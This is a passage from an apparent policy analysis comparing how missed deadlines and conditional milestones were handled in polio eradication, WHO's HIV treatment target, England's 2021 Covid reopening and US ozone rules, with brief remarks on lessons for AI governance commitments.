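The Polio Oversight Board, which moved the date, consists mostly of representatives of the organisations that do the work or pay for it. GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025) lists a chairman from the Gates Foundation and members from Gavi, Rotary, WHO, UNICEF, Saudi Arabia, the European Commission and the CDC. The board set no penalty for missing the earlier date. According to GPEI's announcement, it asked donors for more money, raising the budget from $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion. The new total covers eight years instead of five, so average spending would fall from about $960 million a year to about $860 million.

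By late October 2026, Afghanistan had reported 42 wild polio cases for the year and Pakistan seven, according to *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (Memish and Ahmed, 2026). The two countries had 52 together in all of 2025. Pakistan has improved a great deal, but Afghanistan's count has doubled, and its vaccinators have not gone house to house since late 2024.

The programme will almost certainly miss its 2026 date too. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) still gave 2026 as the year for stopping the wild virus and 2028 for stopping type 2 outbreaks, but polio paralysed several more children in Kandahar after July. Certification by the end of 2027 looks just as unlikely, since Africa had its last case of home-grown wild polio in 2016 and was not certified until 2020.

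Money is also short. GPEI is concentrating its 2026 spending on the places at highest risk. WHO's director for Africa said that countries there were doing the same, leaving other vulnerable communities without adequate protection (Ake, 2026, *World Polio Day*). Vaccination rounds needed against a type 2 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no funding.

### A fixed target and changing methods

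Through all these extensions, GPEI never redefined success as a small number of cases, partly on principle and partly because the virus spreads again from wherever it survives. GPEI estimates that if the effort stopped, polio would paralyse many thousands of children a year within a decade.

The polio target has grown in one respect. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus, which can spread among children where too few are immune and change back into a form that paralyses. In 2022 the programme added eliminating type 2 outbreaks of this vaccine-derived virus to its goals, according to GPEI's *Sustaining a Polio-free World* (2025). The body that certifies eradication has since decided to require only "elimination" of vaccine-derived viruses, which is a weaker finding than eradication. It did so partly because some people with immune disorders keep shedding the virus indefinitely,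 which outside scientists can check.

Better detection has made the target of zero polio harder to reach, because tests can now find the virus in countries that would have looked clear in 1995. The programme first looked for paralysed children, but the wild virus paralyses only about one in 200 of the people it infects. It now also tests sewage and compares the genes of the viruses it finds. In October 2025 scientists in Hamburg found wild polio in sewage and matched it to virus from Afghanistan, although nobody in Germany had fallen ill.

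Emergency status for polio has probably lost some of its force. In May 2012 a committee of the World Health Assembly approved a resolution calling the completion of eradication a "programmatic emergency", according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Intensification of the global polio eradication initiative* (2012). Two years later WHO declared the spread of polio an international public health emergency. The committee advising on that declaration held its 45th meeting in May 2026.

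### The Independent Monitoring Board

The Independent Monitoring Board began reporting on the polio programme's progress in 2010, after the programme had missed two dates and gone through several plans. Its chairman is Sir Liam Donaldson, a former chief medical officer for England. The other members are former Iraqi health minister Ala Alwan, former CDC director Tom Frieden, and Susan Goldstein, a South African professor of public health. Alwan was also a WHO regional director, so he and Frieden have both held senior posts in the programme's partner organisations. They know the programme well but are not complete outsiders.

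The board does its own analysis, largely with GPEI's data, and does not show GPEI drafts of its reports. At its July 2025 meeting, which lasted more than 30 hours, the board heard from almost 100 people. It had published 13 reports by August 2016 and published 11 more over the next nine years, so it now reports about once a year.

The board's clearest success came early, in 2011, when it warned that the programme was heading for another miss and urged governments to treat polio as an emergency. The 2012 resolution followed, and the countries where the virus was still endemic drew up emergency plans. Late in 2012 the board also recommended vaccinating travellers from those countries. WHO adopted this recommendation in May 2014, after the virus had spread abroad again. The board could change priorities within months when governments agreed with it, but WHO took a year and a half to adopt the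 travel measure, which is a long delay when dealing with an infectious disease.

The Independent Monitoring Board's forecasts have been good. In its 2023 review, halfway through the current strategy, the board correctly judged that the programme would very probably miss that year's deadline for the wild virus and did not have the vaccine-derived virus under control. It was less sceptical about Pakistan, where the virus seemed to have gone from its old strongholds. The board's *The Glass Mountain* (2025) cites emerging research that attributes most of that improvement to pandemic restrictions, which had reduced people's movement. Many children still lacked immunity. GPEI had stopped classing the strongholds as endemic so that it could concentrate on another area, and the virus returned to them in 2024.

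This is a difficult case for any system of milestones. Pakistan's numbers were accurate and the programme was close to its target, but most of the improvement had other causes. A reviewer who looked only at case counts would have let the programme move to the next stage.

The monitoring board has no power to change a date or withhold money, which matters for anyone who wants a comparable board for AI. In July 2024 it discussed possible changes of course with GPEI's managers. The Oversight Board decided on the extension that same month, before the monitors had published their report. The monitors later complained that GPEI had "rolled forward" its deadlines without strong evidence that the result would be different. GPEI welcomed the report and promised "ambitious, operational shifts", but it was slow to meet even the monitors' much smaller request to include coverage of the injected vaccine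 in the weekly polio bulletin.

### The 2016 vaccine switch

Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced an oral vaccine against all three types of polio with one against types 1 and 3. Nobody had found the wild type 2 virus since 1999, while the type 2 part of the vaccine was still causing outbreaks. Withdrawing it was sensible in principle, but risked leaving children born later with little protection against type 2, so any outbreak that continued after the switch could spread further each year.

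GPEI had therefore set entry conditions in its plan for 2013 to 2018. In *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, Molodecky and Sutter (2024) compared these conditions with what was in place. The table lists the main conditions.

| Condition | Standard | Position at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2 eradicated | Confirmation by the global certification commission | Met in September 2015 |
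| Replacement oral vaccine | Licensed, with enough for every country | Met |
| No persistent type 2 outbreaks from the vaccine | None that had lasted six months or more | One reported in Nigeria that month; others undetected |
| Injected vaccine, which cannot start outbreaks | At least one routine dose in every country using oral vaccine | About half the doses needed; 20 countries had to wait |
| Emergency stock of type 2 vaccine | 750 million doses in the original plan | 519 million doses |
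| Ability to stop outbreaks | A workable response plan and an organisation to carry it out | Not met |

Some of these failures are clear only in hindsight. The officials who approved the switch could not have counted outbreaks that nobody had detected, and they learned how poor the outbreak response was only when it failed. But the shortage of injected vaccine was known by 2015, and the programme went ahead anyway. GPEI had also decided in the years before the switch that a smaller emergency stock would do, so a stock that fell short of the earlier requirement counted as meeting it.

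Under the plan, the switch would wait until at least April 2017 if a persistent outbreak turned up between March and September 2015. WHO's vaccine advisers were to confirm the date in October 2015 (GPEI, *Cold chain OPV Switch Monitoring Guidelines*, 2020). But GPEI had no rule for a shortage of injected vaccine or for an outbreak discovered between October and April, when the Nigerian one came to light.

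At first the switch looked like a success. In *Study shows "the switch" was a success*, Roland Sutter, then at WHO, called it a major achievement. Two years later, only four countries had outbreaks, but the numbers then rose quickly.

| Year after the switch | Type 2 vaccine-derived cases | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 84 | 7 |
| Fourth | 544 | 21 |
| Fifth | More than 1,000 | 24 |
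| Sixth | 758 | 20 |
| Seventh | 601 | 20 |

In the eight years after the switch, these outbreaks paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries. There had been 318 cases in 15 countries in the six years and four months before it. GPEI spent more than $1.8 billion responding to outbreaks. Sutter later left WHO and wrote the evaluation with one co-author. It called the switch a failure, while GPEI's *Draft Switch Report* (2024) had called it "an unqualified failure". GPEI commissioned the evaluation and the CDC paid for it, but it reads like an independent judgement, and Sutter had reversed his own published view.

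A fair comparison should include the harm the old vaccine would have continued to cause. In rare cases it paralyses a child who receives it, and GPEI's *OPV Cessation* puts the cases due to type 2 at up to about 200 a year. If the old vaccine had stayed in use, it might have caused up to 1,600 such cases in eight years. Outbreaks at the earlier rate would have added about 400, for a total of up to about 2,000. This total is still well below 3,300, but the gap is much smaller than the tenfold rise in outbreak cases suggests. The gap might be smaller still, because the programme was planning fewer vaccination campaigns and expected more outbreaks as a result.

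Molodecky and Sutter mostly blame what happened after the switch. Pakistan and Syria stopped their first outbreaks with large, repeated vaccination rounds, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not. By mid-2017 GPEI had halved both the number of rounds it recommended and the number of people each round should reach. It cited research to justify the fewer rounds, but it reduced their reach mostly because vaccine was in short supply. The live vaccine used against outbreaks could also start new ones, so a weak response was sometimes worse than a slow one.

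The programme could not easily go back because manufacturers had stopped making type 2 vaccine in bulk. GPEI had an independent monitor throughout this period, but no one had decided in advance how many cases would count as failure and prompt a change of course. GPEI commissioned a formal evaluation only in August 2023. Molodecky and Sutter think that a review in the second or third year could have corrected the response before the virus became established.

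Before the next withdrawal, which will end all routine use of oral vaccine, they want the programme to show that it can close an outbreak within six months. They also want written definitions of success and failure, progress checks every three months and a verdict after two years. They advise taking as long as needed, and in 2024 they thought meeting the conditions would take at least five years.

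### Three million people on HIV treatment by 2005

WHO's best-known HIV target lasted for a much shorter time. On 1 December 2003, WHO and UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, launched "3 by 5", a plan to have three million people in poorer countries on antiretroviral drugs by the end of 2005. About 400,000 people in those countries were taking the drugs at the time, and three million was about half the number who needed them.

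By the end of 2005, WHO and UNAIDS counted about 1.3 million people on HIV treatment. Jim Yong Kim, who led WHO's HIV work, had publicly apologised that November and said the effort had started too late. The count reached three million around the end of 2007, two years after the deadline.

In July 2005, with the target of three million people clearly out of reach, the leaders of the G8 countries promised to come as close as possible to universal access to treatment by 2010. The UN's members adopted the same aim, and WHO did not set a new date for the old target. The new target was much larger but vaguer, since almost any result could be described as "as close as possible". At the end of 2010 about 6.6 million people were on treatment, less than half of those eligible. The number eligible had grown because WHO had meanwhile advised starting treatment earlier in the illness.

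In 2011 UN members again set a numerical target, 15 million people on treatment by 2015, and the world reached it in March 2015. WHO had published the earlier figure of 1.3 million and never called it a success. The unit stayed the same throughout, so anyone could compare the number of people on treatment with each promise. Seen alone, the 2005 change might have looked evasive, because a bigger promise with a later date drew attention away from a large miss.

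### Whether repeated deadlines help

The argument for ambitious dates is that they attract money and effort that cautious dates would not. Under "3 by 5", the number of people on treatment more than tripled in two years, and governments agreed to a larger goal even though the target was missed by more than half. WHO was not responsible for all of this. The United States had announced a $15 billion AIDS programme in January 2003, the Global Fund was paying for treatment in many countries, and drug prices had fallen sharply. The date probably helped by giving health ministries something to plan for, but nobody can say how much.

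Polio eradication has kept its supporters despite a long record of missed deadlines. The Communication Initiative, a group that promotes communication in development work, noted after a 2008 resolution that political and financial support was continuing even though deadlines had been missed. Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for 'fresh thinking' and 'country ownership'* reports that donors had spent $22 billion over 37 years. They held another pledging event in Abu Dhabi in December 2025. When GPEI announced its latest extension, the Oversight Board's chairman, Chris Elias, told Reuters, in a report carried by Arab News, that the end of such an effort always feels hard, which may be true but would justify any number of extensions.

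The Independent Monitoring Board links the missed targets to donor fatigue and a feeling that the programme is running out of ideas. It thinks that donors respond to visible victories, such as the end of polio in India, and that the programme has gone too long without one. The funding gap partly supports this, since GPEI was already well short of its budget before the American cuts of 2025. The cuts themselves are poor evidence of donor fatigue, because the United States was leaving WHO and closing its aid agency, and polio was one of many programmes that lost money.

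Memish and Ahmed, who visited both countries for the Oversight Board, write that repeated campaigns also frustrate people who lack other basic services. Some communities have boycotted polio campaigns for that reason. Meeting a milestone can also weaken the effort. After Africa's certification in 2020, WHO's regional office let hundreds of experienced staff go. Nigeria's polio team has admitted some complacency, and the country became a main source of type 2 outbreaks.

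Missing a date seems to do less damage than setting a new one without a convincing change of plan. HIV treatment fell far short of its target, but treating each extra person did some good and was a sign that the method worked. Polio eradication is harder to defend year after year, because 12 cases and 2,000 cases both count as a miss, and only a believable new method gives donors a reason to expect a different result.

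To be ready for the April 2016 switch, the Democratic Republic of the Congo ran two back-to-back national vaccination rounds in March and April, after almost a year without any that covered type 2. Immunity was still too low in places, and the live vaccine from that period started new outbreaks. By 2024 the country had recorded more than 700 cases of vaccine-derived type 2 polio.

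## England's 2021 reopening: dates that depended on tests

The polio programme made its 2016 vaccine switch without meeting several of its own conditions. In 2021 the British government also set conditions in advance for lifting England's third Covid-19 lockdown. In June it judged that the country was not ready for the last step and delayed it by four weeks. It took the step in July, when there were about four times as many new cases a day as when it decided on the delay.

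Earlier reopenings had gone badly. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, none of the UK's four governments had a plan for leaving the first lockdown when they entered it. In July 2020 ministers lifted most of England's restrictions despite advice that this was high-risk. *Covid Inquiry*, a Devon blog post by Owl (2025), reproduces what appears to be a longer summary of the Inquiry's findings. That summary adds that the governments continued with plans to relax the rules for Christmas while cases grew rapidly, and changed course only on 19 December.

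### Four steps and four tests

Boris Johnson's government published its roadmap out of lockdown on 22 February 2021. The table is based on its short version, the UK Government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021).

| Step | Earliest date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 March, then 29 March | Schools reopen, then small groups may meet outdoors |
| 2 | 12 April | Shops, hairdressers and outdoor restaurants reopen |
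| 3 | 17 May | Indoor restaurants and cinemas reopen, and small groups may meet indoors |
| 4 | 21 June | All legal limits on social contact end, and nightclubs reopen |

Ministers called the approach "data, not dates". Each step had a "no earlier than" date, so it could be delayed but not brought forward. If infections had collapsed in March, shops would still have stayed shut until 12 April, because the government wanted to see the effect of one step before it took the next. It allowed four weeks for the effect to show up in the data and another week to give the public notice. The plan set no final date for lifting restrictions, so they could in principle have lasted as long as the tests were not met.

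The timetable had no slack, with each step set exactly five weeks after the one before, counting from 8 March. The full version of the roadmap, the UK Government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021), warned that a delay to Step 2 would push back every later step. Ministers also departed slightly from their own rule at the start by letting people meet outdoors from 29 March, only two weeks before Step 2, so they could not have seen the full effect of that change when they decided on Step 2.

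Before each step, the government would check the latest data against the same four tests.

| Test | What the wording left open |
|---|---|
| "The vaccine deployment programme continues successfully" | How many doses a week count as success |
| "Evidence shows vaccines are sufficiently effective in reducing hospitalisations and deaths in those vaccinated" | How effective is sufficient |
| "Infection rates do not risk a surge in hospitalisations", meaning one "which would put unsustainable pressure on the NHS" | How many patients the health service could sustain, and how small the risk had to be |
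| "Our assessment of the risks is not fundamentally changed by new Variants of Concern" | How large a change is fundamental, and compared with what |

The government commissioned modelling from its scientific advisers and published it, so outsiders could follow much of the reasoning. But ministers alone decided whether England had passed the tests. Steps 2 and 3 went ahead on their earliest dates.

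### The June delay

Around the time of Step 3, the Delta variant became dominant in England. On 14 June, a week before the earliest date for Step 4, Johnson postponed it to 19 July. New cases had reached about 8,000 a day and were rising by 64 percent a week (Prime Minister's Office, *Vaccination programme accelerated as Step 4 is paused*, 2021). Hospital admissions in England were rising by 50 percent a week. Delta appeared to spread 40 to 80 percent more easily than Alpha, the variant behind the winter wave.

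The Prime Minister's Office announced that the "four tests have not been met", without saying which had failed. In *2021 Statement on Covid-19*, the health secretary, Matt Hancock (2021), pointed Parliament to the fourth test and reported that Delta made up over 90 percent of cases. England seems to have passed the first two tests, since vaccination was ahead of plan and the Prime Minister's Office announcement put two doses at 92 to 96 percent effective against hospitalisation with Delta.

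The third test was harder to judge. In its paper of 9 June, SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), the government's modelling group counted 121 hospital admissions in England on 6 June. That was a small number, but only about five doublings below the January peak, which works out at roughly 3,900 a day. At 50 percent growth a week, the doubling time is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.5} \approx 1.7 \text{ weeks}$$

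so five doublings would take less than nine weeks. Growth would slow as more people became immune, but the modellers could not say how soon.

Every scenario they ran for reopening on 21 June produced another large wave, with a peak that could be well below or well above January's. The height depended on vaccine effectiveness and Delta's advantage, neither of which had yet been measured properly. Using cautious rather than optimistic assumptions about the vaccines tripled the peak, and varying Delta's advantage within a plausible range changed it fivefold. SPI-M-O concluded that it could not say with confidence whether reopening on 21 June might put unsustainable pressure on the NHS. Since the test was whether infection rates "risk" a surge that would cause such pressure, the natural reading is that England failed this test too.

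The modellers expected a four-week delay to cut the peak in hospital admissions by a third to a half. More people would be vaccinated by then, and the school holidays, when the virus spreads less, would be closer. The delay would also provide better data. The roadmap had assumed that four weeks were enough to see the effect of a step, but Delta had spread as Step 3 took effect, and the modellers could not yet separate the effects of the two.

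### What the government did with four weeks

The government shortened the gap between vaccine doses for people over 40 from twelve weeks to eight, because a single dose protected much less well against Delta. Someone who had a first dose on 15 May could now have the second on 10 July instead of 7 August. On the figures the government published in July, one dose prevented 80 percent of hospitalisations and two prevented 96 percent, so people with one dose were five times as likely to be hospitalised as people with two. The government also set 19 July as the date for offering every adult a first dose, two weeks earlier than planned, and offered extra testing in areas with many Delta cases.

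The decision therefore combined a hold with stronger safeguards. Waiting helps only if protection grows faster than the hazard, and the government acted to speed up protection. It relaxed a few restrictions and tightened none. From 21 June it lifted the 30-person limit on weddings and wakes, and it let trial events with large crowds continue, including some matches at the European football championship.

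In the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *Modelling Step 4 of the UK Government’s Spring 2021 “Roadmap”* (2021), one of the school's modellers called a delay sensible but pointed to its harm to people's lives and livelihoods, especially in hospitality.

The government added a review after two weeks, so that Step 4 could go ahead on 5 July if the data improved rapidly. That was a reasonable way to shorten a delay that might prove unnecessary, but ministers announced a delay of "up to" four weeks and gave no rule for extending it if the data got worse. The February date had been the earliest on which Step 4 could happen, whereas in June ministers presented the new date more like the latest. Johnson had also promised that progress would be "cautious but irreversible", and he repeated this in his statement of 14 June, which the MP Rebecca Harris (2021) published on her website.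 That promise gave the government more reason to be sure before it took Step 4.

### Reopening while infections rose

The data did not improve enough for Step 4 to go ahead on 5 July. On 12 July Johnson confirmed that it would go ahead on 19 July. The table compares the two decisions. Hancock's vaccine totals in June imply that about 30 million people, somewhat under 60 percent of the UK's adults, had received both doses.

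| | 14 June: wait | 12 July: reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New cases a day | About 8,000 | More than 30,000 |
| Daily hospital admissions in England | 121 (on 6 June) | 461 |
| Estimated growth of the epidemic in England | 3 to 6 percent a day | 3 to 7 percent a day |
| Adults with two doses | Somewhat under 60 percent | Two thirds by 19 July |

Of these measures, only vaccination had improved. Yet ministers declared in the UK Government's *Prime Minister confirms move to Step 4* that England now met all four tests.

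The advice ministers had received five days earlier gives some support to the view that they reinterpreted the third test. In its July paper, also titled *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), SPI-M-O found that most scenarios now had a peak below January's, but it still could not rule out a wave at least as large as January's. In June, that kind of uncertainty had counted against reopening. In July, the government said that current data "does not suggest" unsustainable pressure on the NHS. The original test required ministers to be satisfied that there was no such risk, while the July wording required only that the data did not point to one. Anthropic shifted the burden of proof in a similar way when it rewrote its promise to pause.

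The government replied that vaccination had weakened the link between infection and serious illness. The test had always been about hospitals, so a rise in cases alone did not mean that England had failed it. On 12 July, Johnson reminded the public that scientists had predicted this wave when the government set out the roadmap (UK Government, *PM statement at coronavirus press conference*, 2021). Admissions were still about an eighth of their January peak.

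This reply is right up to a point, but admissions can still grow when their link to cases is weaker. SPI-M-O had noted in June that the ratio of admissions to cases had been roughly stable since April, so each doubling of cases would lead to a doubling of admissions. If vaccines cut the share of infected people who need hospital to a quarter of what it was, admissions reach any given level two doublings later than they otherwise would, which at June's growth rate means about four to six weeks. Admissions stay below that level only if the epidemic runs out of people to infect first.

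The improved projections are better evidence for the government's case. Delaying Step 4 had allowed millions more vaccinations. New data showed that Step 3 had increased transmission less than feared, and the first estimates of how well vaccines prevented hospitalisation with Delta were close to the modellers' optimistic assumptions. Timing was also an argument for reopening, since fewer infections in the summer would mean more in the next wave. None of the four tests covered that trade-off, although it was sensible to consider it.

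The fourth test had a different problem, which was that it had no stated baseline. England failed it in June because of Delta, which was still dominant when England passed in July. Passing was justified if evidence on vaccines had brought the risk back down to roughly what ministers had expected in February, but not if ministers had got used to Delta and no longer counted it as a change. The announcement that England had passed is consistent with either explanation.

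On the whole the July decision looks defensible, and most of the new evidence behind it was public. But the government said the third test was "met", which was more than the modellers could support. Its description of the move as "a balance of risks", in the same announcement, was more accurate.

### What the missing numbers allowed

Leaving numbers out of the tests had an advantage. If ministers had in February set a limit of 10,000 cases a day, it would have blocked the July reopening, even though by then a much smaller share of cases led to hospital admission. A limit on hospital admissions would have stayed useful for longer, because hospital capacity does not depend on how many people are vaccinated.

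Nobody had given the modellers such a limit. SPI-M-O wrote in July that it did not know how many daily admissions would put unsustainable pressure on the NHS. It advised putting contingency plans into action at half that number, because infections that had already happened would probably double admissions over the next two to three weeks whatever the government did.

The trigger would be 500 admissions a day if the limit was 1,000, and nearly 2,000 if the limit was close to January's peak. England was at 461 on the day Johnson confirmed the reopening, so ministers could have been close to needing their emergency plans or a long way from it, and they could not tell which from the test. The lower limit was plausible. SPI-M-O calculated that 1,000 admissions a day, with an average stay of nine days, would fill 9,000 beds, and warned that levels below the earlier peaks could still cause severe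 disruption.

Even with a numerical threshold, the government would have needed a rule for uncertainty. In July, half of the scenarios from the University of Warwick's team had long periods above 1,000 admissions a day, even with central or optimistic assumptions about the vaccines. Whether England passed would depend on how much risk was acceptable, and the modellers could not say how likely each scenario was. Ministers would still have had to use judgement, but the public could have seen what risk they were accepting. Without a threshold, the same people could fail England in June and pass it in July without showing how much its situation had changed. Each repeat of a test also gives England another chance to pass by luck.

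The government did set numerical targets for the hold itself, which outsiders could check in a way that nobody could check the four tests. In June it said that by 19 July it would have offered a first dose to every adult and both doses to about two thirds. In July it reported that it was on course to meet both targets, and that two thirds of adults would actually have received their second dose.

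### After 19 July

The size of the wave after the reopening depended heavily on how quickly people returned to normal behaviour. In Warwick's main scenarios, daily admissions peaked at about 500 to 950 if the return took around seven months, and at 1,300 to 4,800 if it took one month. The government could not have counted on the slower return when it declared the test met.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry approved of the June delay, finding that all four governments had learned from the earlier lockdowns when they postponed relaxing the rules to give the vaccine rollout more time. It was more critical of their approach in the second half of 2021, which it concluded "had an element of risk". Omicron was less severe than earlier variants but spread much more easily, and from November 2021 to June 2022 the UK had over 30,000 deaths among people with Covid-19. The Inquiry thought the consequences would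 have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as the earlier variants or if the vaccines had worked less well.

In the longer summary that Owl reproduced, the Inquiry adds that advisers had repeatedly identified a variant able to escape immunity as the biggest strategic risk. The fourth test was designed for that risk, but the government applied the tests only before each step, and the last step was on 19 July. The government kept some contingency measures and promised to review its guidance in September, but said it would avoid new restrictions if possible.

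## US ozone limits: a missed deadline brings stricter rules

When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it decided in advance what would happen if American cities with too much ozone missed their deadlines. An area that misses its deadline gets a later one and stricter rules. In England, by contrast, ministers chose how to respond when the country failed its reopening tests in June 2021. The EU imposed no comparable automatic requirements when it postponed its high-risk AI duties.

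Ground-level ozone, often called smog, forms when pollution from vehicles and other sources reacts in heat and sunlight. The Act controls its two main ingredients: volatile organic compounds (VOCs), such as solvent and petrol vapours, and nitrogen oxides, which come mostly from burning fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a national limit for ozone, and each state writes plans to bring its areas within it.

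### Five classes

The Act sorts areas above the limit into five classes. The most polluted areas need the largest cuts, so they get the most time but also the heaviest duties. The classes and the time allowed in the table come from the U.S. Code's *Classifications and attainment dates*. The offset ratios and most of the plant sizes come from the next section, *Plan submissions and requirements*, and the 100-ton figure comes from EPA's *Required SIP Elements by Nonattainment Classification*. The dates are for the current limit of 70 parts per billion, which EPA adopted in 2015. For most areas, the time allowed is counted from 3 August 2018.

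| Class | Ozone level in the 1990 law (parts per million) | Time allowed | Deadline for the 2015 limit | Major source (tons a year) | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.121 to 0.138 | 3 years | August 2021 | 100 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Moderate | 0.138 to 0.160 | 6 years | August 2024 | 100 | 1.15 to 1 |
| Serious | 0.160 to 0.180 | 9 years | August 2027 | 50 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Severe | 0.180 to 0.280 | 15 or 17 years | August 2033 or 2035 | 25 | 1.3 to 1 |
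| Extreme | 0.280 and above | 20 years | August 2038 | 10 | 1.5 to 1 |

The ozone levels are for the 1990 limit, and EPA has set new cut-offs for later limits. A major source is a plant that emits, or could emit, at least the amount shown. Anyone who builds a new major source must use the strictest pollution controls and obtain offsets, which are cuts in the same pollutant, usually at other plants in the area. At a ratio of 1.2 to 1, a plant that adds 100 tons needs cuts of 120 tons. In severe and extreme areas, the ratio falls to 1.2 to 1 if the state requires every existing major source to use the best available control technology.

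The state's duties also grow. In a moderate area, it must plan to cut VOC emissions by 15 percent in six years. In a serious area, it must normally cut them by a further 3 percent a year after that. Its plan for a serious area must also set out in advance extra measures that take effect "without further action by the State or the Administrator" if the area misses an interim milestone.

In an area classified as extreme, a state may count on technology that nobody has developed yet, as long as the first ten years of cuts do not depend on it. The state must commit to fallback measures and submit them at least three years before it expects to use the new technology. AI developers similarly rely on undeveloped technology when they promise safeguards that are still research problems.

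### A plant that emits 40 tons

Suppose a paint factory emits 40 tons of VOCs a year, has no capacity to emit more, and is in a marginal area that keeps missing its deadlines. The factory is below the major-source threshold of 100 tons while the area is marginal or moderate, and below the 50-ton threshold when the area becomes serious. When the area is reclassified as severe, the threshold drops to 25 tons and the factory becomes a major source without having changed anything. It then needs a federal operating permit and may have to install new controls.

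A competitor that wants to build an equally large factory needs no offsets under these rules until the area is classified as severe. It then needs 40 × 1.3 = 52 tons of cuts, or 40 × 1.5 = 60 tons if the area is extreme. Where the state already requires the best available technology at existing major sources, it needs 48 tons in either class.

Offsets can be hard to find in an area where most plants have already cleaned up, so moving up a class can stop some new projects altogether. That gives local businesses a reason to press the state to meet its deadline. The incentive is rather blunt, because a company that wants to expand may have had nothing to do with the missed deadline.

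### What happens after a miss

Southeastern Wisconsin, which includes Milwaukee, has been reclassified twice under the 2015 ozone limit, from marginal to moderate and then to serious.

The state first certifies the readings from its monitors. EPA takes the fourth-highest daily reading at each monitor for each of three years and averages them. The highest average in the area is its "design value", which EPA compares with the limit. For the August 2024 deadline, the three years were 2021 to 2023. EPA then had six months to decide whether the area had met the limit and publish its decision.

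An area that fails to meet the limit by its deadline moves up "by operation of law" to the next class or to the class that matches its current ozone level, whichever is higher, although it can't move to extreme this way. EPA decides only whether the area met the limit and can't block the move because the consequences would be too harsh. The new deadline is the one for the higher class, still counted from the original start, so a moderate area gets three more years and a serious one gets at least six.

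EPA found in *Findings of Failure To Attain and Reclassification of Areas* (2024) that areas in Wisconsin and four other states had missed their deadline to meet the ozone limit. It published the finding on 17 December, about four months after that deadline and within the time it had to do so. The threshold for a major source in southeastern Wisconsin dropped from 100 tons to 50. Plants between the old and new thresholds normally have twelve months to apply for a major-source permit, according to the National Law Review's *Expansion and Development in Southeast Wisconsin Will Once Again Be Limited* (2026).

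Wisconsin went to court in February 2025, arguing that EPA had made procedural errors and ignored pollution from other states. EPA took no position on the state's request to suspend the change, and the court granted the request that September. The court lifted the suspension on 24 November 2026, with the case still undecided.

The suspension did not move the next deadline, August 2027. If EPA again uses the three latest full years, it will judge the area on data from 2024 to 2026, making summer 2026 the last ozone season that counts. The stricter rules were suspended for that whole summer, so during that period Wisconsin had the extra time without the duties that were supposed to come with it.

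### One-year extensions

When an area narrowly misses its deadline, the state can ask for a one-year extension, which would keep the area from moving into a stricter category. The state must have kept all the commitments in its plan for the area, and the area must have exceeded the limit no more than once in the year before the extension. An area can have at most two of these extensions. EPA has adapted the one-exceedance test to later limits, which allow for a few high-ozone days a year.

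Under the 2008 limit of 75 parts per billion, 36 marginal areas had a deadline of July 2015, according to EPA's *Determinations of Attainment by the Attainment Date, Extensions of the Attainment Date* (2015). EPA (2016) gave eight of them an extra year and moved eleven up to moderate. The other seventeen met the limit.

A state that has skipped some of its promised measures can't get the extra year, however close it came. A state that kept every promise is also refused if its latest year was bad, even if the cause was unusually hot weather. The extension therefore helps only states whose bad year came earlier in the three-year period.

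### Fees for severe and extreme areas

Major sources in a severe or extreme area that misses its deadline must pay a fee, but a severe area does not automatically move up to extreme. The U.S. Code's *Control of interstate ozone air pollution* and the sections printed with it set the fee at $5,000 for each ton of VOCs a plant emits above 80 percent of its baseline, charged every year until the area officially meets the limit. The rate rises with inflation and has more than doubled since 1990. EPA's *Guidance on Developing Fee Programs Required by Clean Air Act Section 185* also applies the fee to nitrogen oxides.

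A plant with a baseline of 100 tons that keeps emitting 100 tons pays for 20 of them, or $100,000 at the original rate. If it cuts its emissions by a fifth, it pays nothing. The baseline is normally what the plant emitted in the deadline year or what its permit allowed, whichever is lower. A company that cleaned up before the deadline therefore starts from a lower baseline and has to cut another fifth to escape the fee, which is a little unfair.

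If a state does not collect the fees, EPA must collect them and can add interest. A severe area that misses its deadline must also keep cutting emissions at the same pace. New plants there face the extreme-area rules after three years, or immediately if ozone is still very high or the area has missed its latest interim milestone. The Act exempts areas with fewer than 200,000 people if they have taken every required measure and can show that ozone from elsewhere keeps them above the limit.

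### Asking for a higher class

A state can also ask EPA to move an area to a higher class before it fails, and EPA must grant the request. Five areas in California moved up this way when EPA (2018) first classified areas under the 2015 limit. A state might do this to gain time, since a serious area that becomes severe has until at least August 2033 to meet the limit instead of August 2027. A state could have asked to move a moderate area straight to severe and gained nine years, but every plant there emitting between 25 and 100 tons would then have become a major source.

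This has two advantages over an ordinary extension. The law sets the stricter rules in advance, so the state can't negotiate weaker ones. The state also has to admit early that it will miss the deadline, which gives it more time to prepare.

The penalty for missing a deadline may be too weak where industrial plants are not the main source of pollution. In the Los Angeles Times' *44% of Americans breathe dangerously polluted air. In California, it's 82%* (2026), Will Barrett of the American Lung Association said pollution in the Los Angeles region came largely from transport. Severe areas must offset emissions from any growth in traffic, but the rules on plant size and offsets do not cover cars already on the road.

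A long deadline also means relying heavily on promises. In autumn 2026, EPA proposed approving a plan for California's San Joaquin Valley that depends on the state's commitments to cut emissions by 2037, according to *EPA proposes approving San Joaquin Valley plan for 2015 ozone standard* (2026), from the AI-assisted news service Headwaters Wire. Approval would at least make those commitments enforceable under federal law.

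### Whether the design works

The air has improved in many places. Southeastern Wisconsin has met the 2008 limit since 2012, though it now struggles to meet a stricter one. The classes are one possible cause of the improvement, but the federal government has also tightened its rules for cars and fuels, and nobody can observe how the same city would have done without the classes.

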